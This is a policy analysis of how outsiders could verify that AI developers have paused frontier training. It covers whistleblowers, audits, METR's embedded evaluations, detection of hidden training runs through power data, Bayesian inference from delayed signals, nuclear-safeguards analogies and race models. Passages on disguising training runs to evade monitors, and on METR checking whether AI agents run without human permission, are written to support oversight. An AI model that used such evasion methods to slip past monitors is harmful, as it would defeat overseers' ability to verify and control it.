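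This calculation treats each person's decision as independent, but colleagues share an employer and fears. If fear cuts each person's monthly chance of speaking up to 0.1 per cent, the figure for 200 people falls to 45 per cent. How a developer treats people who speak up may therefore matter as much as how many people know.

Staff also have little reason to report a restart that doesn't break a promise. Some of OpenAI's employees knew on 1 October that reinforcement learning had resumed, but the public learned of it from the company 22 days later.

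Whistleblowers can expose a breach, but they have nothing to report if the halt is honest, so a verifier has to ask questions to confirm it. Scher suggests that inspectors interview researchers about what they have worked on since the rules took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at a site. An official from the researcher's own country might sit in to prevent misconduct, though this would probably inhibit a researcher who had a breach to reveal. Interviews could start within days if the verifier already had the right to hold them. Staff can lie, so the verifier would want to question several people separately and compare their accounts.

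An auditor can read the developer's logs, which list the jobs that ran, the chips they used and when they saved a model's weights. If a run has really stopped, its entries end. A cheating developer could leave a run out, so the auditor would also compare the logs with code changes, meeting notes and records from the chips. The delay depends mainly on how often the auditor is allowed to check. Scher considers it easier to have developers keep records and hand them over on request than to install full-time auditors, but the resulting evidence is weaker.

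Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the developer's consent by intercepting messages, recruiting a source, or watching for chip rentals and hiring. Scher thinks AI research is harder for them to find than past secret weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. How long it takes to get evidence depends largely on luck, and an agency may then withhold what it knows to protect its source.

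### Why a halt on research is harder to verify

All these channels work better for a large training run than for research, which can involve very few people and chips. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett of the new methods behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 operations. At the speeds assumed earlier, eight H100s perform 10^21 operations in under four days, and a training run of 10^26 operations is 100,000 times larger. Even MIRI's strict draft treaty would not require anyone to register a cluster that small, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

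Some research is harder to hide. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a developer that wants to push the frontier has to test them on more chips. Few people have the skills to do this research. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate, which is few enough to interview. But AI companies are automating this work. Once models can do most of it, a secret project will still need chips but hardly any experts, so fewer people could report it.

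Inspectors also have to decide what counts as forbidden research. They can tell whether a training run is in progress without knowing its purpose, but an experiment meant to make a model cheaper to serve may also reveal a better way to train one. Scher leaves open which research should be forbidden. He doubts that inspectors could enforce most realistic definitions by classifying chips' activity, so they would have to learn the purpose of the work from code, documents and staff.

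An AI system could read the code and experiment logs and pass on only possible violations, which would avoid exposing every secret. The verifier would need to be sure that all the relevant code went through the system and that nobody could trick it. An easier method is to require signed statements, perhaps from five or more employees in different divisions, that no forbidden research is active or planned. Scher expects these to fail against a highly competent cheat, but the cheat would still need several employees to lie in writing, and some might refuse.

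The table gives Scher's view of how ready the most relevant mechanisms are. The lags are rough estimates that assume the verifier already has the access it needs.

| Mechanism | Readiness or precedent | Likely lag |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels | Straightforward to set up | Days to months; possibly no report at all |
| Interviews | Straightforward to set up | Days to weeks |
| Intelligence gathering | Well established | Unpredictable |
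| Signed staff statements | Straightforward to set up | Until the next statement is due |
| Full-time auditors | Used at every US nuclear power plant since 1978 | Hours to days |
| Records on request | Used in chemical weapons inspections | Days to weeks |
| AI review of code | Similar tools already look for bugs; making them trustworthy to a verifier needs more work | Minutes to days |
| Tests for unexplained gains in a model's abilities | Possible, but only a reason to investigate further | Months, since the breach must first produce a better model |

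Scher guesses that a treaty with research bans backed by legal penalties would reduce work on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. A company's voluntary halt would not carry those penalties.

### METR's access to AI companies

METR, a non-profit evaluation group, is the nearest thing to an independent auditor at the leading AI companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared private information on how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving. METR was assessing whether AI agents inside the companies could run without human knowledge or permission, not whether training had stopped.

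The companies could not block the report, but they decided what METR could publish from their private information. Until a company had approved some of that information for publication, it could also leave the project without METR telling anyone. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

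*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October, shows the value of private access. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they had also read the company's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

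A second review had a similar result. Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below double and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

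In both cases the private material was less reassuring than the public version. Two reviews of one company's report are a small sample, but a rival should expect the public account of a halt to omit some of the awkward details too.

METR has also worked inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on training compute, staffing and unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems.

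On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now had desks and company equipment in its offices. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

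### Whether an embedded evaluator could certify a halt

An evaluator already working inside a company could probably verify within days that large training runs had stopped. It could look at the jobs on the company's clusters, see when each run last saved its weights, and ask several engineers separately what they were doing. Verifying a halt on research would take longer, because the evaluator would have to understand what many small experiments were for.

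METR's published work has been much slower, though it dealt with harder questions. The Frontier Risk Report came out on 19 May, 64 days after the period it assessed. The study of research speed-up appeared 12 weeks after METR's staff started at Anthropic and a week after they finished. At either pace, a certificate for one of OpenAI's completed halts in 2026 would have arrived after training resumed. For the evidence to be useful to a rival, the evaluator would need advance permission to publish a short finding as soon as it had one.

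The certificate could cover only what the evaluator had access to. That might include every cluster on the company's internal systems, but not a site the company had kept off them. The evaluator might hear rumours of such a site, but would then be in the same position as anyone else who received a tip.

The evaluator could probably tell a rival its conclusion but very little of the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some information is too commercially sensitive to publish, such as compute and training details, which are what would prove a halt. In the study of research speed-up, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still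 share its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material.

A similar arrangement could work for a halt. A statement such as "Anthropic stopped all pretraining on 20 November" would give competitors little technical help, particularly if the company had already announced the halt. But competitors would have to trust METR's word and could not learn more through informal channels. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to unreleased models by codename.

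If METR had access to two rivals, it could check both halts without either company seeing the other's records. METR has already worked with four leading developers, and Anthropic mentions a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But METR would have to be more willing to compare companies, because a rival deciding whether to match a halt needs to know whether both sides have done the same thing. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety.

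A single certificate could also be out of date by the next day if the company resumed training. The evaluator could instead promise a statement every Monday while the halt lasted. If a statement did not appear, the rival would know within a week that something had changed, even if the company had withdrawn the evaluator's access. This would prevent the silent exit that METR allowed in its pilot.

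Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

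The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because a developer can withdraw an outside evaluator's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. For a short halt that both companies want to prove, access on the developer's terms may be enough. A Chinese developer, or a government that distrusted American institutions, would have little reason to accept METR's word and would probably want its own inspectors.

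### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An evaluator also depends on what employees feel free to say. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

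Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in online posts. Korbak wrote that the company told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

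OpenAI disputes this. On 9 October it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, but it has not published what the three shared. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the researchers were careless with secrets or were dismissed for being frank with an evaluator.

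The effect on other employees may be similar in either case. The three researchers feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If METR asks an engineer about a training run, the engineer now has a reason to say less or to check with a lawyer first, which takes time. An evaluator that can read the logs directly depends less on such conversations. A company could also state in writing which questions its staff may answer, starting with whether a given run is active.

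### Legal protection for whistleblowers

US law protects some of the people who might report a false halt, but the protection is poorly suited to such reports. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has barred developers of frontier models from retaliating against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents and who report certain dangers. An engineer who only operates a training cluster may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law.

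SB 53 also limits who may receive the report. It covers disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, but not to METR, a journalist or a rival. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel too, but a report that stays inside the company does not shorten a rival's observation lag.

Whistleblower protection is also less certain when a halt is voluntary, because restarting is normally legal. SB 53 protects employees only if they reasonably believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the developer has broken the act. The act prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. A company that claimed to have stopped training for safety reasons while continuing in secret might violate that rule, but an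 employee could not be sure that a court would agree. The European Union's AI Act has the same gap. It extends the bloc's whistleblower protections to reports of breaches of the act, and breaking a voluntary promise does not necessarily breach it.

Scher models rewards for whistleblowers on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The programme deals with violations of securities law, so it could help if a company misled its investors about a halt. Developers could cover more cases themselves by promising in writing, when they announce a halt, that any employee may report an undisclosed restart to a named outside evaluator without penalty.

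## From late and partial signals to a judgement

An analyst who advises a government or a rival developer will rarely have proof that a halt is real. More often, the analyst will have a few signals of different ages, or no news at all. Harack and colleagues describe verification as inference from all available information, using imperfect tools in combination. Simple probability can help the analyst decide how much each signal should change their mind and how early it must arrive to be useful.

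### Where the delay comes from

The observation lag has five stages. The table gives invented figures for them in the case of a government watching a site where a rival has switched off its training chips.

| Stage | Cause of the delay | Days | What technology can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trace appears | The cooling takes time to slow down | 2 | Little, unless the sensor is closer to the chips |
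| Collection | The next satellite pass is up to five days away | 2.5 on average | A lot: continuous sensors remove the wait |
| Analysis | Someone has to interpret the image | 5 | A lot: software can do much of it in seconds |
| Attribution | Analysts have to rule out maintenance, a change of tenant or a move to another site | 14 | Some, but this mostly takes access and explanations |
| Decision | Officials clear the finding, brief their superiors and argue about it | 7 | Very little |

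The total is 30.5 days. Perfect technology for collection and analysis would save 7.5 of them and leave three quarters of the delay.

Identifying undeclared work is slow even when a sensor detects it quickly. The electrical-current monitor that Kimpson tested raised alarms within seconds, but an alarm meant only that the chip was doing something undeclared, and somebody would still have to find out what. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time even when the undeclared work was unrelated to AI.

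### Combining several channels

If a channel has the same chance of revealing a halt on every day after the halt begins, its mean lag is one divided by that daily chance. If two channels are independent, their rates add. Mean lags of 60 and 90 days give a combined rate of 1/60 + 1/90 = 1/36, so adding the slower channel cuts the average wait for the first news from 60 days to 36.

The gain is smaller if the channels depend on the same events. If half of the slower channel's reports come from leaks that also reach the faster one, only the other half adds to the combined rate. That rate is then 1/60 + 1/180 = 1/45 per day, and the mean lag is 45 days. If the overlap is complete, the mean lag is 60 days.

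Several channels can also miss the same violation. Extra sensors at a declared site won't reveal a training run somewhere else, but a whistleblower might.

Repeated readings from one sensor have the same weakness. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the electricity use of a whole data centre and looked for the regular rhythm of a training run. The most effective disguise they tried hid the run in 73 per cent of five-minute windows, and 13 per cent of the disguised runs escaped detection for the whole day, because a run that is hard to detect in one window is usually just as hard to detect in the others. If the windows were independent, about 78 of the 288 in a day would reveal training, compared with about three false detections at an honest site, and practically no run would escape.

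### What silence means

Silence is evidence too, but its meaning depends on what the analyst is waiting to hear.

Take first a rival that may have stopped without announcing it. Let q be the probability, before any evidence, that it halted on day zero, and let ω be the news rate, the daily chance that outsiders notice a halt they have not yet noticed. Fudenberg and Koh use the same kind of lag in *Racing to Ruin*. The chance that a real halt is still unnoticed after t days is e^(−ωt). Silence can therefore arise in two ways: the rival halted and nobody has noticed (probability q·e^(−ωt)), or it never halted (probability 1 − q). The probability of a halt, given the silence, is

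q·e^(−ωt) / (q·e^(−ωt) + 1 − q).

With q = 0.5, a mean lag of 30 days and 60 days of silence, the probability that the rival has stopped is 0.12. An analyst who started at even odds should now think the rival is probably still training.

Silence has the opposite meaning after a declared halt, because the analyst is now waiting for news of a breach. Let p be the prior probability that the developer is complying, and δ the daily chance of detecting a breach that began on day zero. After t days without an alarm, the probability of compliance is

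p / (p + (1 − p)·e^(−δt)).

With p = 0.7, a mean breach lag of 90 days and 90 days without an alarm, this is 0.86.

Both formulas assume that news could arrive from the first day. If collecting and processing the evidence always takes at least 20 days, silence on day 15 is not evidence. Suppose the 30-day mean lag consists of 20 fixed days and a random wait averaging 10 days. The simple formula would lower the probability of an unannounced halt to 0.38 by day 15, when it should still be 0.5. By day 60, the simple formula would give 0.12, but the correct figure is 0.02.

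The second formula also assumes that the verifier would eventually detect any breach. Let u be the share of possible breaches that its channels could never detect, perhaps because the training is at a hidden site. The term e^(−δt) then becomes u + (1 − u)·e^(−δt). If u is one half, 90 days without an alarm raise the probability of compliance only to 0.77, and even an indefinite period without one cannot raise it above 0.82. A broken monitor has the same effect. Kimpson gave one monitor a faulty reference recording. It raised as few alarms during permitted work as a good monitor, but flagged only 0.17 per cent of known training.

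An honest developer may also secretly restart training later, with probability ρ each day. Each day without evidence of a breach makes an old breach less likely but leaves time for a new one. These effects balance when the probability of compliance is 1 − ρ/δ, and continued silence moves the estimate towards that value whatever its starting point. If ρ is 1/360 and the mean breach lag is 90 days (δ = 1/90), the value is 0.75.

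The table compares these cases. The last three columns all begin with p = 0.7 and a 90-day mean breach lag.

| Days of silence | Unannounced halt (q = 0.5, 30-day mean lag) | Declared halt | Declared halt, half of breaches undetectable | Declared halt, restart chance of 1 in 360 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 60 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
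| 90 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 180 | 0.002 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The last two columns are probably more realistic. They suggest that waiting can't make an analyst 95 per cent sure of a declared halt. That level of confidence requires wider coverage or a shorter breach lag.

### False alarms

Monitors sometimes raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an alarm suggests a breach. It is the chance of the alarm if the rival is training, divided by the chance of the same alarm if it isn't. Multiplying the prior odds of a breach by this ratio gives the odds after the alarm.

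The test developed by Kimpson and colleagues flagged 87 per cent of the hardest runs within a day and had a target false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. At those rates, an alarm multiplies the odds of a breach by 0.87/0.001 = 870. If the prior probability of a breach is 30 per cent, an alarm raises the odds from 3 to 7 to about 373 to 1, a probability of 99.7 per cent. If the prior is 1 per cent, an alarm raises the probability to about 90 per cent.

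That ratio depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which comes from simulated data. Innocent work can also have a regular rhythm, and Kimpson and colleagues mention large batches of offline inference and servers that only read users' prompts. If such work set off the alarm on 1 per cent of honest days, the ratio would fall to 87.

Other signals are much weaker. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. In simulations with moderate noise, its method could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. Such a jump might mean that someone had broken an agreement to slow down. But the method also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none, so its likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6, even if it never misses a real one.

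| Alarm | Likelihood ratio | Breach probability, from a 30% prior | From a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power monitor, as simulated | 870 | 99.7% | 90% |
| The same, if innocent work triggers it on 1% of days | 87 | 97% | 47% |
| Apparent jump in AI progress | 2.6 at most | 53% | 3% |

An analyst can multiply the likelihood ratios of two alarms only if the alarms are independent. A faulty cooling system could disturb both the power readings and the thermal images of a site, and treating the two as separate evidence would count one fault twice.

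Checking every day also creates false alarms. A test with a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate, started afresh each morning, has a 31 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Kimpson and colleagues limit this risk by accumulating evidence. They convert the score of each five-minute window into a number that averages one at an honest site, multiply these numbers together, and raise an alarm only if the product passes 1,000. The chance that an honest site ever triggers the alarm is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. This guarantee assumes that the windows at an honest site are independent, and a background job lasting for weeks could make that assumption false.

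In a search for hidden sites, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones because almost every candidate is innocent. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of them far larger. Suppose there is one secret site among 1,000 innocent ones, and a test catches 90 per cent of secret sites but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It would flag about 50 innocent sites, so a flagged site would have less than a 2 per cent chance of being the secret one. That is enough to justify inspecting the site, but far too little to justify accusing its owner.

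### Timely detection in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons, and it has a standard for how quickly it should detect a diversion. The 2001 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines three terms:

- A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.
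- Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.
- Detection time is the longest acceptable delay between a diversion and its discovery. It should roughly match the conversion time.

The IAEA assumes that the state already has the necessary plants, has tested the process and has built the other parts of the bomb. Even under these assumptions, conversion times vary widely with the starting material, and the agency sets different goals for detection.

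| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of either | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Either, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

For metal, the detection goal is at least three times as long as the conversion time, so a state could finish the parts before inspectors noticed the material was missing. A book chapter published by FDD (2017) adds that when the agency evaluated its own work in 2000, it gave more weight to accounting for the full quantity of material than to doing so on time. Nuclear safeguards are a useful model for AI, but they do not always meet their own standard for timeliness.

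The IAEA doesn't aim for certainty either. Its 2001 glossary gives 90 per cent as a "high" detection probability and 20 per cent as a "low" one, with false alarms usually at 5 per cent or less. The 2022 edition says that "absolute assurance" is not possible and that the risk of early detection is meant to deter cheating.

### A detection deadline for AI

For AI, the counterpart of a significant quantity is the amount of training needed to produce a model the halt is meant to prevent. The conversion time is the remaining computation divided by the speed of the available chips. The table uses the chip speed assumed earlier, and its largest cluster matches Anthropic's site in New Carlisle.

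| H100-equivalents | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 90 days | 2.5 years |
| 32,000 | 9 days | 90 days |
| 818,000 | 8.5 hours | 3.5 days |

Real training would not speed up in full proportion to the number of chips, so a cheating developer would need longer than the shortest times suggest. These times still show that one deadline can't suit every site. A 30-day lag might be acceptable for a small hidden cluster but too long for the largest declared data centres, which need almost continuous checks.

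How often the verifier should check also depends on how much computing is left. If a developer stops a 90-day run when it is 80 per cent complete and keeps the saved weights, it could finish in 18 days. A developer that has postponed a run, as Anthropic did in November, would need the full 90 days. The verifier should check the halted run more often, because it is comparable to plutonium metal, which needs little further work to become a weapon.

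With a constant detection rate, the chance of catching a breach within T days is 1 − e^(−T/m), where m is the mean lag. A 90 per cent chance requires m to be no more than T/2.3, or 39 days for a 90-day run. The two independent channels, with a combined mean lag of 36 days, would just meet this standard, giving a 92 per cent chance. The partly overlapping channels, with a mean lag of 45 days, would fall short at 86 per cent. A single channel with a mean lag of 90 days would give only a 63 per cent chance.

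The verifier also needs time to respond. If governments take two weeks to agree on what to do, detection has to come within 76 days, and even with the independent channels that would happen only 88 per cent of the time.

A cheat that disguises its work may give the verifier more time. In small-scale training, the most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result. With that overhead, a 90-day run would take about 174 days on the same chips, so tips, inspections and other channels would have almost twice as long to reveal it.

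Whether 90 per cent is a sensible target depends on how the gain from cheating compares with the penalty. Parshall uses the standard result that a rational cheat is deterred if the chance of being caught is above gain/(gain + penalty). That threshold is 50 per cent if the gain equals the penalty, and 90 per cent if the gain is nine times the penalty.

A developer could build a decisive lead without finishing a large forbidden run, through several smaller runs or research that needs few chips. The IAEA similarly distinguishes abrupt diversion, which takes a significant quantity of nuclear material at once, from protracted diversion, which takes it a little at a time. For AI, evidence of a violation has to arrive before the forbidden run ends or rivals can no longer catch up, whichever comes first. Nobody knows when rivals could no longer catch up, so any figure for that point is a judgement.

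### Why the deadline moves

Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They measured how capability rose with computing within three families of Llama models, each family trained with a single recipe, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods.

At that rate, efficiency grows by a factor of 6^(90/365), or about 1.56, over a 90-day lag. If a developer secretly restarted on the day of a halt and was detected 90 days later, each of its chips would by then do the work of about 1.56 chips at the start. The three model families gave very different results, from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, so the 90-day factor could be anywhere from 1 to 2.6.

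This means the verifier has to find smaller sites over time. A capability that takes 32,000 H100-equivalents three months to train today would need about 5,300 for the same three months a year later. After about eight months, the number would fall below 10,000, where Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to fail. Scher and Thiergart, who assumed only a threefold annual gain, conclude that monitoring has to cover a growing amount of computing, or a large amount from the start.

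To keep preventing the same capability, a legal limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 within a year.

Faster progress also shortens the longest training run worth starting. Parshall calculates this length in years as one divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. His figure of four and a half months assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and it falls to about 3.6 months if efficiency grows sixfold. The same growth makes a secretly trained model lose its value sooner, so discovering it late does the cheat less harm and prevents less.

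How much efficiency grows during the lag depends heavily on whether the halt covers research. Efficiency gains come from research, which most of the halts in 2026 left running. In Parshall's scenario of a treaty that restricts research, efficiency grows by only 50 per cent a year, or by a factor of 1.1 over a 90-day lag. A halt on research is harder to verify than a halt on training, but it would give inspectors much more time to verify that training has stopped.

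### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary listed eight kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, and the 2022 edition kept that figure. A comparable threshold for AI would be badly out of date after one year.

Nuclear material is also scarce, and the forms most useful for weapons have few peaceful uses. Inspectors can weigh it, seal it and count it again. AI chips can do permitted and forbidden work on the same day without leaving the building, so inspectors who have confirmed that every chip is present must still establish what the chips were used for.

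Detecting a violation before it is complete achieves less in AI than in nuclear safeguards. An unfinished bomb part is of little use, but a training run produces usable models along the way, so stopping it at 80 per cent may leave the cheat with most of what it wanted. Late detection is also a worse failure in AI. Inspectors may be able to recover diverted plutonium, but a developer can copy a finished model's weights in minutes, and nobody can be sure of having deleted every copy.

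For AI, unlike nuclear weapons, the worst case is also close to the normal one. The IAEA's conversion times are usually pessimistic because few states have a tested bomb design ready for the plutonium. A frontier developer, however, has the chips, staff and code ready.

The IAEA has legal rights of access and reports its conclusions once a year. That schedule suits a treaty that lasts for decades, but OpenAI's completed halts in 2026 lasted two weeks or less. No AI inspectorate yet has comparable rights of access. In the meantime, analysts can adapt the IAEA's rule that a refusal of access is a possible anomaly. If a developer withdraws an evaluator's access during a halt, an analyst should lower the probability of compliance, even if no sensor detects training.

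## Whether to stop first when the stop will be seen late

A developer willing to stop training can wait for evidence that its rival has stopped, or it can stop first and count on the rival to follow. If it stops first, the rival may keep training throughout the observation lag. Economists have used models of races to work out when a firm can wait that long without falling too far behind.

### Earlier models of races and late news

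*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides how much safety to give up to finish sooner. More teams and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, the danger also rises as the teams learn more about each other. But each team chooses only once in the model, so no team can watch another stop and respond.

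In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) modelled states racing to use a military technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. They found that revealing rivals' capabilities can reduce or increase the risk. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close have more reason to cut corners on safety. The model deals with knowledge of how strong a rival is, not knowledge that it has stopped. Inspectors verifying a halt could easily reveal both, for instance by disclosing how far the halted AI model had got.

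*Delayed-response strategies in repeated games with observation lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2014) extends the folk theorem to games in which players learn of each other's moves after random delays. The theorem holds that patient players can sustain cooperation in a game that repeats indefinitely, because each can punish a cheat in later rounds. The paper's solution to the delays is for everyone to wait before responding, long enough that the relevant news has almost certainly arrived. That works when waiting does little harm, but in a race towards a dangerous technology, a disaster could happen during the wait.

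*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier of Fudenberg and Koh's two papers, combines the danger, the choice of when to stop and the delay before a rival finds out about the stop.

### When two firms would both rather stop

The model has few parts:

- Two identical firms start level and advance at the same speed. Each chooses only when to stop, and a stop is permanent.
- A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.
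- While at least one firm is still advancing, a disaster can strike at rate λ, the disaster hazard. The hazard depends only on how advanced the leader is, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
- Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over, and they go on earning from what they have built.
- The firms discount future profits at rate r.

A firm that advances for one more moment raises all its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. It continues if the percentage gain per unit of time is greater than λ, the probability per unit of time of that loss. Fudenberg and Koh define the threshold τ^R as the first point at which two equally advanced firms would no longer gain enough to justify the risk, even if each expected the other to stand still from then on.

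If firms see each other's stops instantly, no equilibrium takes the technology past τ^R. (An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither firm can improve on alone.) The argument works backwards:

1. Suppose the race has reached τ^R and one firm has stopped. The other firm's further progress is no longer worth the risk, so it stops too.
2. Now suppose both are still running. Either firm can work out that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop at once.
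3. If the firm continues instead, the best it can hope for is that its rival stays where it is. Even then, continuing is worth less than stopping, so the firm stops.

Step 1 depends on the assumption that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage a firm gains from its own progress. If a rival's progress did reduce that percentage, a firm whose rival had stopped early might still have reason to go on.

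The firms may also stop before τ^R, at different times, but the leader always goes at least as far as a firm would if its rival had never left the starting point. In one of the paper's examples, where two manufacturers compete by cutting costs, this minimum is 0.511 units of time, close to the τ^R of 0.588.

Reaching τ^R can still be very dangerous. Suppose progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.5 a year and reduces its rival's at 0.25 a year, and the hazard starts at 0.1 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4. The firms stop at τ^R, when the hazard reaches 0.5 after about four years. By then the chance that a disaster has already happened is 63 per cent. If the firms could bind themselves to a common limit, they would stop after 2.3 years, when the hazard reached 0.25, and the chance would be 31 per cent. They would not stop that early just because each could see the other stop instantly,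 since before τ^R each would rather continue if the other stopped. To stop early together, they would need to face some penalty for carrying on.

### What the lag costs the firm that stops first

Fudenberg and Koh then delay the news of a stop. A rival notices the stop at the news rate ω, so the mean lag is 1/ω. Until the rival notices, the firm that stopped makes no progress and its profits shrink, while the rival advances and the hazard continues.

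A firm deciding whether to stop first compares two values. The race value, V_R, is what it can expect to earn if both firms race forever. The stop value, V_S, is what it can expect to earn if it stops now and its rival keeps racing until the rival notices the stop.

Both have simple formulas if a firm's profit grows exponentially at rate α with its own technology and declines exponentially at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh set r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. If time is in years, a firm's profit rises by 65 per cent a year if it advances alone and falls by 22 per cent a year if only its rival advances. If at least one firm keeps advancing, the chance of a disaster within a year is 63 per cent. Because λ is greater than α, the race is already past the threshold, and both firms would prefer a joint stop.

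It is easiest to measure the two values in years of current profit. If both firms race, profit grows at rate α − β, while discounting and the hazard together reduce its value at rate r + λ. So

V_R = 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1/0.85 ≈ 1.18.

If one firm stops first, its profit shrinks at rate β until its rival notices. The rival then stops immediately, and from that point the first firm's profit is safe, worth 1/r = 10 years of whatever it is by then. Combining the two periods gives

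V_S = (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω).

The table shows how the stop value falls as the lag grows.

| Mean lag | Chance of disaster before the rival notices | Stop value, in years of current profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10 |
| 30 days | 8% | 9.1 |
| 90 days | 20% | 7.7 |
| 1 year | 50% | 4.7 |
| 5 years | 83% | 1.9 |
| 15 years | 94% | 1.18 |
| The rival never notices | 100% | 0.74 |

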